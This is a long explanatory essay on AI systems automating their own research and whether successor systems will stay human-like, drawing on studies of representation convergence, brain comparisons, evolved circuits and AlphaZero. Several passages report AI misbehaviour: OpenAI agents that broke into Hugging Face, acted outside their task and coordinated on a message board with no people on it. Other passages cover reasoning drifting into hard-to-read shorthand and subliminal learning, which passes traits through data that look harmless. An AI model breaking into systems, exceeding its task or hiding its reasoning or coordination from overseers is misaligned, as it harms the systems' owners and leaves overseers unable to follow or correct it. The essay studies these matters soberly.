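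He also argues that companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace. If the next year's progress takes twice as much research effort as the last year's, and AI doubles what researchers can do, the two effects cancel. AI would then take over more and more of the work while the rate of progress stayed the same. This would fit the public index, which has shown a steady rate of progress since late 2024.

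Naam also wrote in late September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's report has since weakened that claim. The report is also hard to reconcile with his estimate of the loop's strength. If each round returned only a tenth to a fifth of the one before, the loop could eventually make progress at most about 1.25 times as fast, whereas METR's central figures imply that AI has already made it about 1.7 times as fast at Anthropic. Naam could still be right if the speed-up is confined to tasks that are easy to verify, or if part of it is temporary, for example because a sudden improvement in coding agents let researchers clear a backlog of ideas. He reasonably cautions that he may be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data.

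### After full automation

Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though this is not independent confirmation, since Alan Chan commented on Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Chan and colleagues mainly ask what would happen once AI did all the research. They judge that there is "a coherent pathway" to an explosion through software alone, and that it is consistent with the existing evidence.

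The difference in timing explains much of the apparent disagreement. As people's share of the work shrinks, it limits the loop less (Amdahl's law), so the loop gets stronger even if the other numbers stay the same. A measurement from 2026 therefore can't show how strong the loop will be with no people in it.

After full automation, the automated workforce would also grow as software became more efficient. Chan and colleagues calculate that at the present pace of improvement it would grow a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. If efficiency triples each year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over four years; if efficiency grows tenfold each year, it takes two years. The effect on the pace of progress would depend on the value of r, the supply of compute for experiments and how well so many researchers could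 work at once.

Chan and colleagues argue that the size of the workforce matters because progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked a tenth as fast. This is surely true, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of adding researchers than it seems. When two inputs are hard to substitute for each other, dividing one by some factor slows progress more than multiplying it by the same factor speeds progress up. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights for labour and compute, a company that lost nine tenths of its researchers would progress at 18% of its former pace, while a company with ten times as many would progress only 1.8 times as fast.

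Chan and colleagues take full automation within a few years seriously but do not treat it as certain, and they describe the evidence on what would follow as preliminary. Neither METR's report nor the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues tests what happens after full automation. METR's finding that nothing stood in the way of further progress at Anthropic covers only the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this finding, and its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information.

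### Dated forecasts

Most of the people Severin Field interviewed in late summer 2025 expected AI to go from helping with coding to doing independent research. At the time, METR's only randomised trial had found that AI tools slowed programmers down, and the acceleration METR later measured had not begun. The first half of the interviewees' expectation has largely come true at the leading companies. However, the interviews are only evidence of what well-informed people believed, and such people have been wrong in both directions. The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, according to thezvi, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

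Forecasts with dates attached mostly fall within the next two years, although they concern different events:

- Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year.
- thezvi, writing after METR's report, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.
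- OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, is a target and not a prediction.
- Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

Sceptics such as Naam mostly decline to name a date, so the list leans towards people who expect an early one.

The forecasts also depend on which curve people assume. The share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to 26% in the six months to August 2026. If it keeps rising in a straight line, it will reach about 51% in February 2027 and nearly 100% a year later. If it follows the S-shaped curve common when a new technology replaces an old one, it will pass 90% by February 2027. Two measurements are too few to show which curve is right, and the remaining tasks are probably the hardest to hand over. Both forecasts are also about the share of work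 that AI does, which can approach 100% well before the pace of progress changes by a similar amount.

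## Reasons to expect later systems to stay human-like

If AI comes to lead the research on its own successors, people will have less and less direct influence on how later systems think. Those systems might still resemble people in any of four respects:

- Errors: a system finds the same things difficult as people do and gives the same wrong answers.
- Representations: its internal activity treats the same things as alike, for example by encoding a robin more like a sparrow than like a penguin.
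- Reasoning: it gets from a question to an answer by similar steps.
- Goals: it pursues aims that people would recognise, and makes similar choices when two of them conflict.

Language models can represent colours much as people do, yet do arithmetic very differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained only on text encode colours so that the distances between them closely match the differences people see. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another calculated the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn at school.

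### Minsky on limited minds

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people could hold a conversation with beings from another planet. Every mind has to work with limited time, space and materials, and he believed there are few good ways to do so. The argument applies equally to machines.

Part of Minsky's argument is that some ways of thinking save effort. A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion combinations of features, so a mind that stored whole scenes would never meet the same one twice and couldn't learn from experience. A mind that divides the scene into objects can recognise a chair in a new room. Minsky argued that thinking about causes also saves effort, because it picks out the few features worth acting on, and that goals help a mind decide how to spend its time. He expected aliens to think in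 terms of objects, causes and goals, and to remember, plan and break hard problems into easier ones, because he knew of no alternatives that could evolve so easily.

The rest of Minsky's argument, which he called sparseness, came from an experiment. He and his student Daniel Bobrow wrote out the simplest Turing machines, which are minimal computers that follow a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by making a string of symbols one longer, over and over. Minsky concluded that any search that begins with simple processes will soon find arithmetic, and that no other system closely resembles it. For example, if someone leaves out the number 4, then 2 + 2 has to be 5, which makes 5 an even number.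 Once they have corrected all the other sums to match, they have ordinary arithmetic with different names for the numbers.

An AI system searching for a better successor would probably also try simple designs before complicated ones, so it should keep finding the same ideas. But Minsky called his own arguments very weak. He conceded that they might apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, and that sparseness must fail at some point because complicated things can take many forms. A successor designed by a machine already better than human engineers would presumably be well past the early stages.

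Which methods are economical also depends on the hardware, since a computer can store millions of scenes exactly and search them all, which no brain can do. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned the same arithmetic as people but carries it out differently. Minsky's argument therefore gives good reason to expect machines to share people's most basic concepts, but weaker reason to expect them to share people's methods. It gives hardly any reason to expect the same goals, because an alien could plan exactly as people do and want something else.

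### Human writing, human customers and copied brains

Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting what somebody wrote next, so the model has to learn the distinctions people draw, the explanations they find convincing and the mistakes they make. If most people who discuss a riddle get it wrong, a model that predicts the right answer will often be wrong about what they wrote. This is a reason to expect human-like errors and representations, and perhaps human-like reasoning wherever people write their reasoning down. The argument weakens as models learn less from human text and more from their own attempts at problems, checked for correctness, as they already do in mathematics and coding.

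Customers also give companies a reason to keep systems that people find easy to work with, because customers will leave a model that misunderstands requests or can't explain its work. But a useful machine doesn't have to resemble its users. People value pocket calculators because they don't make human mistakes, and a good assistant needs to recognize common misunderstandings without sharing them. Customers would also have less influence in a fully automated laboratory, where most of a system's work would go to other AI systems and human customers would judge only the finished product.

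Developers also deliberately try to give their models human goals, with partial success. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face followed a rule against tricking people into helping them, but did other things outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned. They had evidently learned the rule but not the general attitude behind it. Pachocki argues that machine intelligence arises through a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so nobody can assume that it will extend human principles to new situations as a person would.

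If engineers scanned a human brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer, the copy would start with human goals and the other traits of a human mind. Robin Hanson imagined an economy run by such copies in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expected them to stay recognisably human for some time, because engineers could copy a brain and speed it up long before they understood it well enough to redesign it. The philosopher David Chalmers also thought, in *The Singularity* (2010), that machines based on human brains would probably begin with human values.

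Starting from a copied human brain would make resemblance likely in all four respects, at least at first, but AI developers haven't started there. In 2024 researchers published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't fully show how each connection behaves or how it changes with experience. AI might eventually make brain emulation much easier, but by then systems not developed from a copied brain would already be doing the research.

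### A social explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who work in a research team at Google, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from better-organised groups rather than better individual brains. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. They expect AI to continue this sequence, with people and agents working together in constantly changing teams, and reject the picture of a single machine improving itself alone.

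Some of their evidence comes from an earlier study, in which Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other colleagues found that the chains of thought of models such as DeepSeek-R1 contain something like a debate. Claims from different points of view are questioned, checked and reconciled. By prompting and amplifying this debate, they showed that it helps explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. Models also produced more of it when developers rewarded them only for correct answers.

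Minsky might have taken this as machines finding an efficient idea that people had already found. But the models were trained on an enormous number of human arguments before anyone rewarded them for accuracy, so the rewards may have strengthened a pattern copied from those arguments.

The claim that people will remain part of the explosion has less support. People took part in the earlier ones because nobody else could. Evans and colleagues write of eight billion people and eventually trillions of agents, and even one trillion would mean 125 agents for every person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were social, but they coordinated on a message board that people had no part in. Evans and colleagues also propose institutions, modelled on courts and markets, in which people and AI systems would check one another. This proposal suggests that people would have to build and defend a role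 for themselves, which is probably right. If so, the history of intelligence isn't a basis for predicting that they will have one.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis," by Huh and colleagues, makes the testable claim that as neural networks get larger and learn more tasks, they converge on the same way of representing the world, whether they learn from pictures or from text. The title refers to Plato's comparison of ordinary experience to watching shadows on the wall of a cave. If photographs and captions are both shadows of the same world, a good enough model of either should recover what that world is like.

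Each model arranges its internal numbers differently, so researchers can't match two models' numbers directly, but they can compare which items each model places close together. Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model encoded most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model encoded most similarly. If three of those ten captions belong to pictures among the ten, the item scores 0.3. The average score over all items, known as mutual nearest-neighbour alignment, runs from 0 to 1.

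Better language models had representations more like those of vision models, and in a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the more capable ones had representations more like each other's. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. The more tasks a model must handle, the fewer representations work for all of them, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. Their explanation is close to Minsky's sparseness, with training in place of evolution.

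They also offer a mathematical argument about models that learn to distinguish things that occur together from things that don't. In an idealised world, such a model encodes two things, a and b, so that their similarity equals, up to a constant:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a) and P(b) are the chances of seeing each thing in a scene, and P(a, b) is the chance of seeing both. Suppose trees and leaves each appear in 10% of scenes. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1% of scenes. If they appear together in 8%, the ratio P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) is 8. This ratio depends only on the scenes, so a model of pictures and a model of captions would arrive at the same similarities. But the proof assumes that each picture has exactly one possible caption, and vice versa, which is never true of real captions.

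The measured agreement was also modest. The highest score between vision and language models was 0.16, so they shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap reflects noise or major differences. They add that developers often set out to imitate human thinking, which could make models resemble people even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

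### Later tests of convergence

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score as more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. On many measures, two unrelated models look more alike when they use more numbers to encode each item. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match well by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

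Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and calculating the score the same procedure would give by chance. After this correction, the upward trend largely disappeared from measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities. The same items were still neighbours in different models, but the distances between them varied. Gröger and colleagues call the narrower claim, that models come to share the same neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

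*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers drew the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. More capable models generally had more of these links in common, but when the links also had to be similar in length, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. So models increasingly agree on which things belong together, but agree much less on how similar those things are.

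A more serious limit is that the original test used only 1,024 pictures. In such a small collection, two models may choose the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. With more pictures, a vision model's closest match for a car may be another car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same model of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so the size of the collection can't explain the fall by itself.

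Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models held steady only when they counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, which is 150,000 items in a collection of 15 million. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. More detailed captions improved the match, but only up to 100 to 250 words. In the original small collection, recent language models did not continue the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though they partly continued it on simpler language tests.

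*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained settings were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure. Gröger and colleagues found this measure unreliable without correction, so the untrained models' high score may be partly an artefact. The paper's more important finding here is that trained models are alike mainly in how they encode a problem and much less in how they solve it, which suggests that shared representations don't lead to shared reasoning.

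Even strong convergence between models would not make them human-like. Models share much of their training text and usually the same basic design, so they could converge for reasons unrelated to brains. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence doesn't show that models have captured a single underlying reality, since some of the convergence may come from chance correlations. And if models did capture that reality, they might become less like people, whose senses pick up only part of it.

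Huh and colleagues found roughly the human arrangement of colours in both text and photographs, but both sources already reflected human colour vision. People wrote the text, and engineers design cameras to record roughly the three bands of light that human eyes respond to. The result therefore doesn't settle whether later systems will stay human-like.

### Comparisons with brains and behaviour

Researchers compare a language model with people directly by recording volunteers' brain activity as the volunteers read or listen to a text, and giving the model the same text. They fit a formula that predicts the recording from the model's internal activity, then test it on text they held back. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the Platonic hypothesis to predict that larger models, models trained on a broader set of tasks, and models that handle pictures as well as text should all match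 brains better.

*Scaling Laws for Language Encoding Models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) had already provided support for the prediction about size. Its predictions of brain activity improved by about 15% as the language models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. That improvement may overstate the resemblance, because a larger model also gives the formula more inputs. Gröger and colleagues cite evidence that such fits can score highly without identifying which models are really brain-like.

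Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested whether the features models share with one another are also shared with people. They selected some sentences and pictures that different models encoded alike and others that they encoded differently. The models' encodings matched brain activity better for the first group. This is probably the best answer to the objection that models might converge only with one another, not with people. However, the result concerns groups of stimuli, and *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) shows that choosing particular pictures can raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models.

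Larger language models do worse at predicting how people read. Readers slow down at unexpected words, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a model gave the word in advance. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, Oh and Schuler (2023) found that the better a model was at predicting text, the worse its surprisal values predicted reading times. Larger models had learned so many names and rare phrases that they gave high probabilities to words that still slowed people down. In later work, Oh and Schuler found that the fit declined after about two billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, far fewer than the trillions used to train today's models.

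Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) qualified this result in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*. They found that predictions from the middle layers of large models, rather than the last layer, fitted human reading as well as those of smaller models, or better. A large model may therefore form something like a human reader's expectations before it produces its own, more accurate ones. This may help people understand the model, although its final predictions are still less human-like.

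Developers can also train a model to imitate human behaviour directly. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) further trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models did in nearly every experiment, and it kept much of its accuracy when the researchers changed a task's story or structure.

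The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that good predictions don't show that Centaur thinks as people do. In their tests, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. If 80% of people choose the left-hand option in an experiment, a model can learn that figure without using anything like the process that led them to choose it. This difference in process appears only in situations unlike the training data, and a more capable successor would probably face many of those.

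### A workspace in a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) provides more direct evidence about reasoning. It starts from global workspace theory, a theory of human thought in which specialised circuits do most of the brain's work without awareness, and only a little information enters a shared workspace, where many circuits can use it and the person can put it into words.

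Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model, on average over a thousand texts, more likely to produce it immediately or later. These patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in activity in any layer, but the model uses them for much more than choosing words. When it had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the patterns for 9 and then 7 appeared, although it wrote neither number.

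In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered that the passage was in French and gave the old currency as the franc instead of the peseta, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Suppressing the patterns altogether damaged flexible reasoning but left most routine abilities intact. People show a similar division between deliberate thought and automatic skill.

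In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark. The two neuroscientists helped develop the theory and wrote at Anthropic's invitation, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it. They also describe several differences between the model and the human brain. The model's workspace seems to hold about six ideas in total, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Activity in the brain keeps circulating by itself, but in the model it passes through the layers once for each fragment of text. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of events.

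Dehaene and Naccache also point out that models' explanations of how they add don't match how they actually do it, and that people have the same weakness. In experiments on choice blindness, volunteers give reasons for choices they never made. So Claude may misdescribe its method of addition much as a person would, even though the method itself is unlike a person's.

The study is somewhat biased towards finding human-like thoughts. It looks for patterns linked to entries in the model's vocabulary, so it would miss an idea that has no word, and everything it finds comes with a human label. This bias doesn't explain why the model also uses these patterns to reason. Nobody trained the model to have a workspace, and Dehaene and Naccache think one emerged because it is useful for flexible planning, much as Minsky would have expected. But the model also learned from the writing of people who, if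 the theory is right, have workspaces, and it may have acquired its workspace by imitating them. A successor that had learned nothing from human text should still develop a workspace if usefulness is the reason, but might not if the reason is imitation.

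## Reasons to expect later systems to become alien

Once AI systems stop learning from people, they could lose whatever they acquired by imitation. How far they might then drift depends partly on how many other ways there are to build a mind. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Aaron Sloman (1984) proposed exploring a space of possible minds, including those of animals and machines, instead of drawing a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote (quoted in Ball 2022). In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Murray Shanahan (2018) adds minds from other planets, minds that could have evolved on Earth but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. Human beings all have the same basic kind of brain, so they presumably fill only a small part of this space.

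Yudkowsky wrote in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. The two designs need not have a common ancestor, whereas people and petunias both inherited ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years because so much else in the cell relies on it.

The number of possible minds doesn't show how much they differ. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many of them, but there are also infinitely many numbers between 1 and 2, all close together. Developers also don't choose minds at random. Nearly all of today's leading language models use the transformer design and learn from much the same human writing, which gives them a kind of common ancestry. An argument that later systems will become alien therefore needs to explain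 why development would move away from human-like minds.

Optimising for results could make later systems alien. Training keeps whatever raises a system's score. The score gives no reason to prefer a human way of solving a problem over a very different one that scores equally well, and training will favour the different one if it scores slightly better. Human-like thinking would then survive only where it is the best way to get results, as Minsky expected for a few basic ideas, or where something else preserves it.

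### Loosening the ties to people

People now keep AI systems human-like by writing their training text, judging their answers and designing them. Recursive self-improvement could reduce the human role in all three.

Go shows how the first tie can loosen. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating games between people and then improved by playing against itself. In the second game of its 2016 match with the champion Lee Sedol, its move 37 surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Language models will probably depend on human text for longer, because no rule can score an essay as the rules of Go score a game.

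The second tie is human approval. People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer ones they can follow, so training on their ratings encourages the model to remain understandable. Training on a test that checks only whether a program runs does not. Another method falls between these two. An evaluator, usually another AI, compares a model's actions with written principles. Pachocki calls this a core part of how companies make modern AI assistants. People still write the principles, but what the model learns depends on how the evaluator interprets them. If each generation of models judges the next, small misinterpretations could accumulate.

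The third tie is that human designers have to understand what they are building. So they divide a system into parts, give each part a clear job and limit how the parts can affect one another. An automated designer may not need to do this. Since the 1990s, researchers in electronics have studied what happens when it doesn't work this way.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described the first circuit that artificial evolution had developed directly on a physical reconfigurable chip. Software can change what each cell of such a chip does and which neighbours it takes input from. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) gives the fullest account. The experiment used a corner of the chip measuring 10 cells by 10. A string of 1,800 bits fixed all the settings, so there were more than 10^541 possible circuits.

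The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz, ideally by putting out 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson didn't provide one. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 billionths of a second, and one cycle of the lower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells couldn't tell the tones apart without a clock.

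A computer started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer made the other 49 from the better-scoring strings, sometimes combining two, and typically changed two or three bits in each. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

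The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800, it distinguished the tones with only brief glitches, and the last of these disappeared around generation 4,100. At some stages in between, the output waveforms would have looked "utterly absurd" to a digital designer, because the circuit was using the cells' continuous electrical behaviour as well as their ones and zeros.

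Thompson then looked for the cells that the circuit needed. He traced every wire that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half of the cells and wires. Next he held cells at constant values, keeping each change if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells couldn't be held constant, but several of these had no wired path to the output. One cell computed a value that wasn't sent anywhere, yet holding that cell constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, but he didn't establish which.

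No engineer would have designed the circuit this way. Thompson pointed out that designing it on paper would require solving equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon, whereas evolution required only measuring how each circuit performed. He thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used much less silicon than a human design would, though he admitted that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

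### Radio chips from Princeton

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University has applied a similar idea to hardware with practical uses. Besides transistors, a radio chip contains metal parts, such as antennas, filters and signal splitters, whose shapes determine how they guide signals. Engineers usually start from a familiar layout and adjust its dimensions, as the group explains in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*. Inverse design instead starts from the desired behaviour and searches for a shape that produces it.

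In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta divide an antenna's surface into small elements that together can form almost any shape. A grid of 20 by 20 squares, for example, each either metal or bare, has more than 10^120 possible shapes. Simulating the electromagnetic behaviour of each one would take far too long, so the group trains a neural network to predict how a shape will behave, and a search program uses the predictions to compare candidates quickly.

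*Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to whole circuits. According to *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*, the team manufactured a handful of the designs, and they worked. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the designs took hours instead of weeks. Many of the shapes look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

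Physicists know the equations that govern these shapes, and a simulator can predict what any of them will do. But people lack a short explanation of why this shape works and a slightly different one wouldn't, and an engineer needs that explanation to modify a design by hand. It is less surprising that the shapes can work better, because a search through almost all shapes includes the familiar ones. A thorough search with accurate predictions should therefore do at least as well as an engineer who considers only familiar shapes.

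AI agents that write code have so far produced much more ordinary designs. The agents behind the BLOOM processor used a standard hardware language and ideas from published research, and AlphaEvolve made its changes in code that Google's engineers could check. The designs probably differ because Thompson and the Princeton group let a program vary the physical object directly, whereas a coding agent has to write its design in a language that people invented to be readable.

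A new AI model is a mixture of both. People or agents write the training program in readable code, and the training run then sets billions of numbers that nobody writes or reads. Even if AI researchers design successors in a conventional way, the finished systems might therefore be as hard to explain as Thompson's circuit.

### What AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. This supports Minsky, since the system can't have copied those concepts from people. But its representations might also contain ideas that people don't have, though people may still be able to learn such ideas.

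Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such ideas in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers took positions in which two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve advanced knowledge. For each position, they looked for a simple pattern of internal activity that was stronger throughout the continuation AlphaZero chose than in those it rejected. In some cases they looked for a pattern that was weaker in the chosen continuation, because a good plan may work by avoiding something. Each pattern was a candidate concept that might explain the choice.

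They then filtered the candidates. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether this version then chose the right moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it better than patterns from games between top human players. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

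The evidence that the remaining concepts are new to people is suggestive but indirect. The researchers ran about 17,000 positions each from AlphaZero's games and human games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent patterns of activity they produced. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and the human games 7,857, although AlphaZero's positions were no more varied than the human ones. However, AlphaZero learned from its own games, so its network might encode them in finer detail even if they contained nothing new.

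Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. They included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who later won the title. Each player tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, the players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards.

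In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to attack, provoked a pawn into advancing, and then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had moved it directly. Provoking a pawn is a familiar tactic, but here the pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough to make a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. After the sacrifice, AlphaZero planned to keep developing its other pieces, whereas players usually give up a queen for something more immediate.

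Schut and colleagues suggest that such differences arise because people and AlphaZero play under different constraints. People learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, which save time but make some good moves hard to see. They also get tired, so they simplify a winning position to finish the game sooner. AlphaZero's training did not reward quick wins, and it learned against an opponent as strong as itself, so it did not need to learn which positions confuse people.

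The study shows that people can learn some unfamiliar machine ideas, but not that they can learn most of them. It had only four players and no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first. The filter also kept only concepts that another network had learned from examples. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or applied to a single position, but some may have been real knowledge that is hard to teach. Learning also takes time, and a new generation of machines could arrive before people understood the last one.

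### Reasoning that drifts from ordinary language

Language models have an advantage over AlphaZero as teachers because they write their reasoning in words. They learn to do this from human text, but later training may reward only the final answer. Suppose one model solves a problem with 500 words of clear explanation and another with 50 words of private shorthand. If both answers are right, the models score the same, unless the developer also penalises length to save computing power, in which case the one using shorthand scores higher.

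Some drift of this kind has already occurred. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without first showing it examples of good reasoning, and reported in January 2025 that the model's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. Later that year, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model used ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in senses that were hard to make out.

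These are still small departures. Bilingual people switch languages too, and most of the reasoning remained readable. Pretraining also makes a model good at continuing ordinary text, so that is at first the easiest medium for it to reason in. Longer training gives the model more opportunity to find a better one. Even then, the change might affect only how it writes its reasoning down, as when a mathematician replaces a paragraph with an equation.

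### What successors inherit

Models also learn from text that other models write, and they can pick up traits that the text does not appear to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They train a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student may then answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

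The effect could be large. In one of the original experiments, a small OpenAI model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before it was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured owls, and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models and in an open Qwen model, and another group found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

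The transfer of traits generally worked only when teacher and student started from the same underlying model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, in which training on any of the teacher's output, even a list of numbers, pushes the student's internal settings slightly towards the teacher's. This also moves the student towards the teacher's other traits if the two started from the same settings, but there is no particular reason it should if they started from different ones.

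The 2026 paper disputes how general the effect is. It attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original numbers fixed and training a small set of added ones. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. If the paper is right, a company that trains all of a model's numbers may see much less of the effect. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on LoRA, but it covers only a very small step of training, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is over a long training run.

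Subliminal learning makes a student model more like its teacher, so it would help preserve human-like traits in a series of models that started with them. But if one generation acquired a strange trait, it might pass that trait on through data that look harmless, and people would not find it by reading the data. A successor built as an entirely new network would probably not inherit either kind of trait this way.

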